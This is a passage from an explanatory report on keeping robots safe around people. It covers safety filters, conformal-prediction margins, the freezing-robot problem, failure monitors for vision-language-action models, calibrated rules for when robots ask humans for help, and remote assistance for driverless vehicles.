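Such limits are difficult to build into a learned policy, so developers often place a *safety filter* between the policy and the motors. They define a safe set of situations, such as all those in which the robot is at least a metre from everyone. The filter allows planned actions that would keep the robot in that set and alters or replaces any others.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter does not let *h* fall faster than *γ* × *h*, where *γ* is a constant that the engineer chooses. In the simplest case, *h* is the gap between the robot and the edge of a person's safety zone. If the robot is driving straight at someone who is standing still, the gap shrinks at the robot's speed *v*, so the rule becomes:

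*v* ≤ *γ* × *h*

With *γ* at 1 per second, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second can keep that speed until the gap is 1.5 metres. It then has to slow down, and its limit is 0.5 metres per second when half a metre remains. If the person is walking towards the robot at speed *w*, the limit falls to *γh* − *w*. When the person approaches at 1.4 metres per second and the gap is one metre, the limit is −0.4 metres per second, so the robot has to back away. The filter selects the command closest to the policy's output that satisfies the rule, which a computer can usually work out within a single control step.

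The commands can also come from a person. The 2026 paper *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* tests a filter on a physical humanoid that an operator controls live. A depth camera on the robot supplies the positions of obstacles. The operator marks the object that the robot is supposed to touch, and the filter excludes it from the obstacles. Serve's sidewalk robots apply the same principle, braking when a supervisor's command risks a collision.

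A barrier function gives a mathematical guarantee only if its assumptions hold. The robot must know where people are and how they will move during the next step, and its brakes must be strong enough to carry out the command. *Can I join you?*, a 2026 paper on repositioning humanoid robots in groups, treats its constraints as hard limits but describes the filter as a safety intervention that does not guarantee collision-free motion. One reason is that a robot under someone else's control may not move as the calculation assumes.

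Engineers can avoid having to predict what people will do by planning for the worst case. In *reachability analysis*, they treat the encounter as a game in which the other person tries to cause a collision, and count a situation as safe only if the robot can avoid the collision whatever that person does. The resulting safety filter is often too pessimistic. In Intent Robotics Lab's lecture slides, *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, an automated car abandons a merge even though the other driver is willing to yield. The slides suggest guarding only against actions that a forecasting model rates as reasonably likely, which makes the filter less cautious but means it depends on the model's predictions.

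### Setting the margin from past errors

*Conformal prediction* sets a margin without assuming that forecast errors follow a bell curve. The developer collects 99 past forecasts, measures how far each person ended up from the predicted position, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a 5 percent limit, the margin is the 95th smallest error. For *n* past errors and a limit *α*, it is the error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

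Suppose the new case and the old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. When the developer adds the new case's error to the list, it is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the margin. This holds for any distribution of errors, even if the forecaster is a neural network that nobody understands. A poor forecaster produces larger errors and therefore a wider margin.

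The guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose 90 percent of the people a robot meets are adults and 10 percent are children, who move less predictably. The margin might be large enough for 98 percent of the adults and only 68 percent of the children, and the average would still be 95 percent. If the robot can reliably recognise children, a developer can collect errors for them separately. The guarantee also averages over the possible sets of 99 errors, so a particular set can easily produce a margin that covers 93 or 97 percent of new cases.

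Strict limits need a great deal of data. For a limit of 0.01 percent, the developer needs at least 9,999 past errors, and even then the margin is simply the largest of them. These errors should come from separate encounters, because 10,000 consecutive measurements of one person crossing a hall are not 10,000 independent cases. Conformal prediction can therefore correct a forecaster's everyday overconfidence, but a developer cannot use it to prove that a one-in-a-million event is that rare without an enormous number of encounters. (Some robots also use it to decide when to ask a person a question.)

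### Margins that adapt to the situation

A fixed margin has to be wide enough for difficult encounters, so it slows the robot down in easy ones. Gonzales and colleagues compared a fixed margin with one that changes during the encounter. They used *conformal risk control*, a method related to conformal prediction that limits the average loss instead of the share of misses. In simulated encounters, they recorded the difference between the predicted and true values of a barrier condition. They found the smallest margin that kept the average excess error below 0.01. They also trained a small neural network to set the margin based on the positions of the robot and the person, the distance between them and other details of the scene.

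They tested the filters in 100 corridor encounters and in five crowd scenarios, each run 100 times. All of the tests were simulations.

| Filter | Corridor: collisions | Corridor: goal reached | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function that ignores uncertainty | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adaptive margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

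The adaptive margin was the best compromise, but with it the robot still hit someone in 3 percent of its trips through a crowd, which is too often for it to work in public. Its constraint-violation rate in the crowd was 53.2 percent, though it recovered from most violations in time to avoid a collision.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the method's name may suggest. It covers only one time step, and the proof adds a buffer of at least *α*/*γ* to the margin, where *α* is the 0.01 target and *γ* is here the permitted chance of failure. If that chance is 1 percent, the buffer is at least 1, which would keep a robot and a person who are both standing still about 1.4 metres apart instead of 1. The algorithm Gonzales and colleagues give for use during movement does not list this buffer, so the test results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

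Busellato and colleagues tested an adaptive margin on an industrial arm working near a hand tracked by a sensor. The filter kept a greater distance when the network was less certain where the hand would go. To make the tests repeatable, a second robot moved a wooden hand at up to one metre per second. A violation meant the arm had come more than 10 millimetres inside its safety distance. Over five runs with each method, an ordinary barrier function averaged 43 violations, a version that used forecasts but ignored their uncertainty averaged 13.3, and the adaptive version averaged 0.2. With a human operator, the averages were 94.3, 34.3 and 2. The adaptive version also finished the job slightly faster than the others.

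The human test included only three runs, with a single operator who made prescribed movements. The filter's distance rule is also a strong preference rather than a hard limit, because the filter can break it at a mathematical penalty to ensure that the calculation always has a solution.

A robot can also be less cautious if it infers what kind of person it has met. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) simulated a car that meets someone crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian or a faster Segway rider, and may be heading for any of nine places. The car starts out unsure of both, updates its beliefs as the person moves, and stops guarding against possibilities that have become unlikely. This method is called a *belief-space safety filter* because the states it treats as safe depend on the car's beliefs as well as on positions and speeds. In 1,000 trials against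 a simulated person trained to cause failures, the car stayed safe in 94.3 percent and completed its task in 99.8 percent. With a filter that considered only positions and speeds, it stayed safe in 77.7 percent and completed its task in 37.6 percent.

Hu then used conformal prediction to certify how often the filter works over a whole ten-second encounter, which avoids the problem with per-step limits. Out of 20,000 simulated encounters, 438 ended unsafely. The car misjudged the person in 475 encounters, and 71 percent of those ended unsafely, compared with 0.5 percent of the rest. Hu therefore trained a separate program to predict misjudgements and certified the filter only for starting situations where the program predicted none. This excluded nearly 5 percent of situations and raised the certified safety level from 97.34 to 99.21 percent. In the excluded situations, the car has to hand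 control to a human driver or use a more cautious filter.

Even 99.21 percent allows one failure in about 127 encounters. Ordinary pedestrians do not try to get hit, so the failure rate on a real street would probably be lower, but the certificate does not establish how much lower. It applies to the simulated person that Hu used, and to others only if they behave similarly.

### When people differ from the data or react to the robot

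A margin can fail far more often than intended when the people a robot meets are less predictable than those in its data. Suppose the forecast error in the earlier example rises from 0.2 to 0.3 metres because the robot has moved from an office to a school. The 0.47-metre margin, which was meant to fail 1 percent of the time, now fails 6 percent of the time. The 0.74-metre margin, which was meant to fail 0.01 percent of the time, now fails about 0.66 percent of the time. The wider margin is still safer, but its stated failure probability is now too low by a factor of about 66, compared with 6 for the narrower margin.

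The robot can cause such a shift itself. When it adopts a wider margin, it slows down or takes a wider path, and people nearby respond by hesitating, speeding up or stepping the other way. The errors in predicting these new movements may differ from those the developer used to calculate the margin. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) criticises an earlier method for calibrating a fixed margin on simulated people with no robot present. The same concern applies to the crowd model that Gonzales and colleagues trained on recordings of pedestrians without robots. Hu's certificate explicitly assumes that the filter does not change how encounters unfold.

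One response is adaptive conformal prediction, in which the robot keeps recalibrating its margin. It widens the margin after each prediction error that exceeds it and narrows it slightly after each error that does not, so the long-run share of misses approaches the chosen limit even when people's behavior changes. But the robot widens the margin only after a miss, and the misses may all come in the first few minutes at a new site. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* notes that this approach needs a long warm-up. Its method simulates how people would respond to the robot's plan, recalculates the margin from those responses and revises the plan. This removes the warm-up but makes the guarantee depend on how realistic the simulated people are.

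In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) repeatedly changes the controller and recalibrates it, and gives conditions under which this process converges. In simulations with two or three agents, success rates improved by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods. A railway station has many more people, and none of these results shows that a conformal guarantee holds when real people react to a real robot.

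Intent Robotics Lab's slides describe a more cautious approach. The robot continually checks how well its forecasts match what a person does, and when they match poorly, it guards against everything that person could physically do. This is sensible with one unpredictable person, but with many of them the robot may have no safe path left.

### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the robot*. In a complex enough scene, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. This can easily happen with the margins calculated earlier. A robot half a metre wide that keeps 0.47 metres from the people on either side needs a gap of 1.44 metres, or about 2 metres with a 0.01 percent limit. In a crowd with one person per square metre, people are typically only about a metre apart.

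Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better forecasts would shrink the margins but are not enough. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk, a row of people approaching shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap. People get through such crowds because others move aside for them. A planner that treats each person's path as fixed does not account for this, and may choose a long detour that is itself dangerous. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

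Trautman instead forecasts the movements of the robot and the people jointly, giving more weight to combinations of paths in which they make room for one another. He tested this approach in 488 runs in a California Institute of Technology dining hall during busy periods, using overhead cameras to track the diners. At densities near one person per square metre, the most advanced cooperative planner did about as well as humans driving the robot remotely. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler method that only reacts to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

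This is unusually good evidence because it comes from a physical robot among people who were there to eat lunch, although overhead cameras give a clearer view of a crowd than most robots get from their own sensors. Still, a cooperative planner's safety depends partly on people being willing to move. Someone looking at a phone may not notice the robot, and someone using a wheelchair may have no room to move aside. The planner therefore has to allow for the chance that a person will not cooperate, and must be able to stop if that happens.

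Other researchers try to prevent the freeze, or to end it by having the robot communicate with people. *Frozone* (2020) uses an ordinary camera to predict the area in which a robot would get stuck, and steers around it early. This reduces freezing in moderately dense crowds but cannot eliminate it without people's cooperation. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes earlier systems in which the robot asks for permission to pass, pulls in its arm or lightly touches someone to get their attention. These systems depend on people understanding the robot, and touching strangers carries a small risk.

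### Safety zones that follow people

Workplaces face a similar trade-off when they restrict robots to protect staff. A factory can make robots drive slowly throughout an area that people use, even when nobody is there. In *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans*, Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues simulated an alternative in which a small exclusion zone moves with each person and robots travel at full speed elsewhere. Robots crossed a 32-by-32-cell grid, and pedestrians walked through a strip covering half of it.

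With few pedestrians, the moving zones let the robots complete more trips. This advantage disappeared at about 25 pedestrians with zones of 3 by 3 cells, and at about nine with zones of 5 by 5 cells. At those numbers, the zones would cover at most 225 of the strip's 512 cells, or 44 percent, so the robots lost their advantage well before the strip was full.

A *probabilistic safety zone* also allows for missing information. If the system stops receiving a person's position, it extends the zone to everywhere the person might have gone, so the zone grows with each missed update. If the system keeps robots out of every possible position, they can eventually become unable to move. If it ignores cells where the person is very unlikely to be, for example with a probability below 0.1 percent, more robots get through, but some enter a zone they should have avoided. Saffre and colleagues do not currently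 recommend this version because it protects people less well than a zone based on certain knowledge.

When a robot estimates the risk of its next movement, confidence about where people are matters more than precision. A robot that is 99.9999 percent confident that a worker is at least 8 metres away does not need to know her exact position. It is less safe if it has an exact position that is only 85 percent likely to be right. A tracking system that reports promptly and signals when it has lost someone is therefore more useful for this purpose than one that measures positions to the centimetre.

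## Recognising trouble and deciding when to ask a person

A robot can keep a safe distance from everyone in a kitchen and still put a metal bowl in the microwave. Margins and filters based only on distance and movement cannot prevent this, because they don't account for what the objects are or whether the robot is doing the job correctly. To get help in time, the robot needs a *monitor*, a program that detects when the policy is failing, and a rule for when a question is worth a person's time.

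Most recent research on monitors concerns *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which are learned policies that turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLAs, these models succeed in as many as 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks from their training, but only 30 to 60 percent at new ones. A household robot would often meet new tasks, so its monitor has to work on tasks that were not used to develop it.

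### What a monitor can measure

A monitor gives the policy a failure score at each moment and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The robot can then stop, go back a step or call a person.

Some monitors detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing the current camera image with images from successful attempts. Others examine the policy's plans. A VLA usually plans a short chunk of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive chunks overlap. If the new chunk contradicts the old one, or if several chunks planned from the same image disagree, the policy may be in trouble. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a check on overlapping chunks with one for unusual signals in the network's last layer.

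Signals inside the network, called activations, can be enough to show that a robot is failing. *SAFE* reports that when a vision-language-action model (VLA) was failing, its activations fell in much the same region whatever the task. A small program trained on successful and failed attempts could therefore recognise failures on tasks it had never seen.

A developer can also use a second model to monitor the video. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a general vision-language model to judge from recent frames whether the robot is currently in a failure state. A single positive result marks the whole attempt as a failure, so occasional errors on single frames can cause many false alarms. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq (2026) tested three families of such models on data from mobile robots. The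 models could support early warning, but the best set-up depended on whether the developer cared most about accuracy, reliable confidence estimates or timeliness.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals on 600 simulated attempts at six tasks, half of which failed. The accuracy figures below give the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect monitor would get 1. For the column on new tasks, the researchers trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three.

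| What the monitor uses | Accuracy, all tasks in training | Accuracy, new tasks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar camera images | 0.88 | 0.67 | 7.3 ms |
| Disagreement among planned actions | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.1 ms |
| Activations, trained on successes and failures (*SAFE*) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.12 ms |
| Activations, trained on successes only (progress probe) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 ms |
| Separate video model, trained further on these tasks | 0.92 | Not tested | 550 ms |

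The monitor that flagged unfamiliar images lost the most accuracy on new tasks. A new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot is doing it well, so novelty is a poor sign of failure for a robot meant to do new things. The video model was accurate but took more than half a second per check, and without the extra training its accuracy was only 0.78. Another check on planned actions, which compared overlapping chunks, scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

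### How early the alarm comes

Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a progress probe, a simple formula that uses the activations to estimate how much of the task remains. They train it on successful demonstrations, labelling the start of each as 1 and the end as 0. If a task usually takes 20 seconds, about 0.5 of it should remain after 10 seconds. An estimate of 0.8 at that point would put the robot 0.3 behind, and the monitor raises an alarm if this gap exceeds its threshold.

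With thresholds that caused false alarms in 5 percent of successful attempts, the probe had caught 19 percent of failures halfway through an attempt and 64 percent by the end. A version of *SAFE* that retains information from earlier moments caught more, 37 and 72 percent at the same points. Many alarms therefore came late, and both methods missed more than a quarter of the failures.

On a physical arm, the probe's accuracy was 0.78 over six tasks, the highest of the methods tested. On the coffee-bean pouring task, its accuracy was 0.26 when its training included that task and 0.84 when it did not. Training on a task should not make a monitor so much less accurate on it, so the results for single tasks, with only 20 attempts each, are probably too noisy to rely on.

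*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a monitor that splits a robot policy's activations into features a person can name, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "about to close the gripper". If the second is active without the first, MIND can report that the policy was about to close the gripper too early. In simulated tests with π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, MIND caught 99 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 percent of successful attempts. The typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure began.

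The results on a physical robot were weaker. In one task, the robot had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. The best version of MIND caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm. With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 94 percent. The typical alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Since the operator usually stopped it about two seconds after something went wrong, the alarm came roughly when the failure began. In a second task, stacking cups, the monitor caught every failure with the second cup and none with the first.

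An alarm at that moment may come in time to fix a badly placed lid, but not to stop a knife from being dropped. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. They train their monitor, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake, because later activations mostly show what a robot looks like after it has failed. The monitor also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help the robot choose between retrying and calling someone.

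The VLA-TuG monitor was scored on the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. In simulation, it averaged 67 to 75 percent on familiar tasks and 39 to 48 percent on new ones. On a physical robot, it averaged 48 percent on familiar tasks and 26 percent on new ones. Random alarms would average about 20 percent at best, so the monitor gave little useful warning on new physical tasks. It still scored highest of the methods tested there, which suggests that the problem is hard rather than that the monitor is unusually weak.

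### Why most alarms may be false

Researchers often test monitors on sets in which half of the attempts fail. A robot that is good enough to deploy fails far less often, so a larger share of the alarms will be false. Suppose a robot fails at 2 percent of its tasks, and its monitor performs as the progress probe did, catching 64 percent of failures and raising false alarms in 5 percent of successful attempts. In 1,000 tasks, the monitor would catch about 13 of the 20 failures and raise 49 false alarms. Only about 21 percent of its alarms would be real, compared with 93 percent in a test where half of the attempts fail.

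If *r* is the share of attempts that fail, *s* the share of failures that the monitor catches and *a* the share of successful attempts with a false alarm, then:

share of alarms that are real = *r* × *s* / [*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *a*]

To promise a minimum for this share, a developer has to know that *s* is high enough and *a* is low enough. *SAFE* sets its threshold with conformal prediction, which limits only *a*. Podolinsky and colleagues look for a threshold that meets limits on both, and their method returns no threshold if the data cannot support those limits. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the limits. Such a result is useful because the developer learns before deployment that the monitor is not good enough.

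On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run for which the method found a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 percent of those runs, compared with at most 21 percent for the older calibration methods. Fourteen runs are too few for precise rates, but they show that calibration on one set of tasks can fail on another even when the policy and monitor stay the same.

### A calibrated rule for asking

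Monitors mostly detect trouble that is already under way. A robot can sometimes avoid trouble by asking a question before it acts. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a rule for when a robot that plans with a large language model should ask. Much of the later work builds on this rule.

The model receives the instruction and a written description of the scene, and proposes four next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

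Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. In a simplified example, the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30, and two other actions 0.10 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.20, both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one the person means. With a cut-off of 0.35, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot would use it without asking.

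The cut-off comes from conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios with known answers and recorded the model's score for the correct option in each. For a success rate of 85 percent, the basic method chooses the highest cut-off that at least 341 of the 400 scores reach. The team then lowered the cut-off slightly so that they could be 99 percent confident that a cut-off based on this particular set of scenarios would achieve that rate. If new scenarios come from the same source as the old ones, the robot will keep the correct option in at least 85 percent of them.

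This holds even if the model's scores are poor estimates of probability. A worse model gives correct options lower scores, which lowers the cut-off. More options then pass it, so the robot asks for help more often. With Google's PaLM 2-L model, a kitchen robot asked for help in 67 percent of scenarios. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favor certain answer letters, it would have asked in 86 percent. The planner reached its 85 percent target with both models.

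For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest score the correct option receives at any step. The success rate then applies to the whole task, so small risks do not add up from step to step.

Researchers tested KnowNo on two physical robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, and the other worked in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds up the highest scores until the total passes a set level. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the rule to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo did.

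| Test and rule | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking a person for help nearly doubled the number of sorting tasks the robot completed, and KnowNo needed fewer requests than the simpler rule to achieve this. The robot still asked in 92 percent of the sorting trials, but Ren and colleagues had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so these rates do not predict how often a robot would ask in ordinary use.

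The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the arm can carry it out. In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan in 87 percent of trials but completed only 76 percent. The guarantee also assumes that the written description includes every relevant object and that the person always answers correctly.

### From choosing a plan to completing a task

*CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps the same basic rule but trains the language model to leave fewer options above the cut-off, which reduces how often the robot asks for help. VLAs need a different approach because they produce movements rather than a short list of plans.

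Some VLAs build each movement from a series of tokens, as a language model builds a sentence, and give every token a probability. In the *SAFE* tests, averages and maximums of token uncertainty were not much better than guessing at predicting failure. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a small network to track how this uncertainty changes over time and finds that the network can indicate when to ask for help. This worked most reliably with detailed labels showing when help was needed. Conformal prediction served mainly as a baseline, partly because it was not designed for a policy that makes a long series of dependent decisions.

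*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by calibrating on the outcome of the whole task. The paper's system, R2-VLA, predicts how far the policy's next movement will be from what an expert would do. If the predicted difference exceeds a threshold, the robot asks the expert to take that step. To choose the threshold, the team has the robot attempt a set of held-out tasks with each candidate value and counts the failures.

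A low failure count might be luck, so the method includes a statistical test. Suppose a developer wants at most 10 percent of tasks to fail, tries ten thresholds on 100 tasks each, and accepts a 10 percent chance of approving at least one threshold that is too lenient. A threshold passes only if the robot fails at no more than 3 of the 100 tasks. The developer chooses the passing threshold with the fewest requests for help.

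On four groups of simulated tasks, R2-VLA raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of policy without requests for help. It met the chosen target in most but not all settings. Its guarantee is more directly useful than KnowNo's because it counts failures of the arm as well as bad plans. However, it treats every failed task as equally bad, whether the robot dropped a spoon or set fire to a towel.

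### When a question is worth its cost

A rule for asking should take account of how much harm a mistake could do. Let *p* be the probability that the robot will make a harmful error if it acts alone, *q* the probability that the person will give a harmful answer, *H* the harm and *c* the cost of asking, in the same units. The cost includes the person's time and the delay. Assuming that the robot can wait safely, it should ask when:

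*pH* > *c* + *qH*

Suppose *H* is 1,000, *c* is 1 and *q* is 0.1 percent, so the right-hand side is 2. If the robot's error probability is 0.5 percent, its expected harm is 5, so it should ask. If the probability is 0.15 percent, its expected harm is 1.5, so it should proceed.

Dividing by *H* gives the break-even probability, *q* + *c*/*H*, which is 0.2 percent in this example. If the possible harm *H* is only 10, the break-even probability rises to 10.1 percent, and the robot should ask only when its chance of being wrong is higher than that. When *H* is very large, *c*/*H* is close to zero, so the robot should ask whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. People do make such errors, as when a remote helper gave a robotaxi in Austin a wrong answer. If *q* were 1 percent in the example, a robot with a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong would increase the expected harm by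 asking.

KnowNo's cut-off does not depend on *H*, so the robot asks as readily about two identical mugs as about a metal bowl in a microwave. If its scores were true probabilities, the robot in the bowl example would have a 45 percent chance of choosing wrongly, and a question would be worthwhile whenever the harm was more than about 2.2 times the burden of asking. The harm is that large for a ruined microwave but probably not for the wrong mug. A developer could use different cut-offs for minor and serious harms, but would have to calibrate each one separately.

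Estimating *p* is harder. The example depends on telling a 0.5 percent chance of error from a 0.15 percent chance, and a monitor that misses more than a quarter of failures cannot do that for a single movement. Developers can estimate such small probabilities for a type of situation, such as crossing a road without signals, if the fleet has encountered it thousands of times. The cost rule is therefore better suited to deciding which types of situation should prompt a question than to judging each moment.

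*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns when asking is worthwhile. The robot explores tunnel-like spaces, and a remote operator can help by setting a point for it to drive to. A conventional rule might send an alert when the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. This program instead learns from 134 recorded missions in simulation to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and after help. Training rewards alerts that lead to progress and penalises unnecessary ones.

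In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, the learned rule improved exploration and reduced unnecessary alerts. It helped novice operators without making experts perform worse, which suggests that a robot's decision to ask for help should depend partly on who will answer. But the training measured the value of help by the area the robot explored. A robot that asks only when help speeds up its work may not ask when it is making good progress towards something dangerous.

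### Help budgets and learning from corrections

Developers often find it hard to quantify the burden of asking a person. They can instead set a *help budget*, for example five requests per 100 tasks, and adjust the threshold until the robots stay within it. The robots should use these requests where help would reduce expected harm the most, which is where (*p* − *q*) × *H* is largest. A budget protects operators from overload, but it fixes the amount of help and lets the risk vary. If a snowstorm produces twenty dangerous situations in 100 tasks, fifteen of them get no help. Liu and colleagues instead fix the acceptable failure rate and then keep the number of requests as low as they can.

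Researchers first developed help budgets largely for training robots. In DAgger (2011), a learning policy acts, an expert labels what it should have done, and the developer retrains it on the combined data. This teaches the policy to recover from its own mistakes, which perfect demonstrations seldom show. ThriftyDAgger (2021) reduced the expert's work by having the robot ask only in situations that were unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, with thresholds set to match how much help the expert was willing to give. Fleet-DAgger (2022) extended the idea to many robots sharing a few people, ranking the robots by how much each needed attention.

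Newer systems differ in how they learn from human corrections. HELP, the 2026 method in which two people look after twelve robots, uses human takeovers to improve the policy itself. R2-VLA leaves the policy unchanged and adds the expert's corrections to a memory of examples. Before each movement, it retrieves similar examples and gives them to the policy as context, so a correction can help the next time the robot is in a similar situation, without retraining.

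Retraining makes the old calibration unreliable because the cut-off depends on the old policy's scores. Suppose the correct option used to reach the cut-off in 85 percent of scenarios. After retraining, the policy might give its first choice a score of 0.95 almost every time, whether or not it is right. If that choice is wrong in 20 percent of scenarios, the failure rate rises from 15 to 20 percent while requests for help almost disappear.

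The situations a robot encounters change as well. A robot that no longer gets stuck at the first step of a task will reach later steps that were rare in the old calibration data. Developers also cannot reuse old scenarios they have trained on, because the policy will score better on those than on new ones. Monitors that use activations have a similar problem, since retraining can change what the activations mean.

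The labelling and computation needed for recalibration need not take long. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step scenarios. Podolinsky and colleagues can retrain their monitor in about seven seconds and choose a new threshold in milliseconds. Collecting new attempts by the new policy is slower, and these may have to include hundreds of failures. A company that updates its policy every week would have to collect new attempts every week, or let the robots ask a person more often until it had enough data.

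R2-VLA avoids some of this because the policy stays the same, and Liu and colleagues prove that their limit on task failures can still hold as the memory grows. Like other guarantees of this kind, the proof does not cover a robot that moves to a different kind of home. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses that problem for detectors like *SAFE* by using training and calibration designed for changed conditions.

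### The confident robot that never asks

All of these rules can miss a mistake that the policy is confident about. If the policy gives a wrong option a score of 0.99, KnowNo keeps only that option and the robot carries it out. The guarantee still holds, because a target of 85 percent allows the robot to fail in 15 percent of scenarios, possibly without asking for help in any of them.

Sinha and colleagues explain why the problem is especially hard for robots built on foundation models. One established way to detect overconfidence is to train several models and see whether their outputs differ, but this takes too much computing power for models this large. Another is to check whether a situation differs from the training data. But developers often have no access to that data, and it is unclear what would count as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet.

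A separate monitor can catch dangerous situations that the policy misses. Suppose the policy's own uncertainty flags 90 percent of dangerous situations and the monitor catches 64 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the share that neither flags falls from 10 to 3.6 percent. But if a common cause, such as a dirty camera, makes the monitor miss half of the situations that the policy misses, and it catches 64 percent of the other half, the share falls only to 6.8 percent. A monitor with its own sensors and training data is less likely to fail for the same reasons as the policy.

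Monitors that read the policy's activations are less independent, but they can still catch some confident errors. In one simulated example in *SAFE*, the monitor raised an alarm when a robot missed the object it was supposed to grasp but went on to make the placing movement with an empty gripper.

Most of these detectors have learned to recognise failed tasks rather than danger. A robot that puts a metal bowl in the microwave has completed the task, and its progress score may look normal throughout. To detect the danger, a monitor would need to represent what the bowl is made of and what microwaves do to metal.

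Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, describe a safety filter that takes such facts into account and blocked a robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave. In a harder example from the paper, someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. A monitor may confirm that the arm will not touch the pitcher and that both objects are familiar, yet the cord will pull the pitcher off the table. An earlier system inferred safety rules from camera images. In 30 physical trials, its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting a boundary in the wrong place. The system stayed within the boundaries it had set, so a more reliable filter would not have prevented those failures.

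Tsai and colleagues also point out that a monitor can rely on outdated information or act too late. A robot's task record may list a cloth as cleaned even though someone interrupted the cleaning halfway through. An alarm about a heavy pan is of little use once the robot has lifted the pan and has nowhere safe to put it down.

Developers can rely less on a robot's confidence by making some requests for help automatic. *Assistron* (2026) describes a robot arm that reaches towards an object by itself and hands control to a person when it is about to make contact, however confident the policy is. A delivery company could likewise require approval at certain crossings. This works for dangers that someone can name in advance, but it leads to many requests that turn out to be unnecessary.

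For other dangers, people have to check a random sample of the tasks in which the robot did not ask for help, because they cannot tell from records of help requests how often it was confidently wrong. If reviewers examine 3,000 such tasks, would recognise any harmful error, and find none, they can be about 95 percent confident that harmful errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 of these tasks.

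## How remote helpers assist working robots

When a robot calls for help, its request goes to a person who sees the scene only through the robot's sensors. Most of the public detail about these helpers comes from American makers of driverless vehicles, because Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked for it. In February 2026, he wrote to seven companies: Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work mainly on passenger vehicles. All seven replied, and his office based *Remote Back Seat Operators* on their answers.

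### One session, from request to record

Interiano explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that an Aurora truck might request help at an unusual road closure. A Motional robotaxi might request it when temporary traffic controls block its way to a passenger. According to Motional's reply, the car comes to a safe stop and sends the helper a description of the situation and a plan for getting through it. Waymo told Markey that its cars may request a second opinion even when the software could confidently proceed alone.

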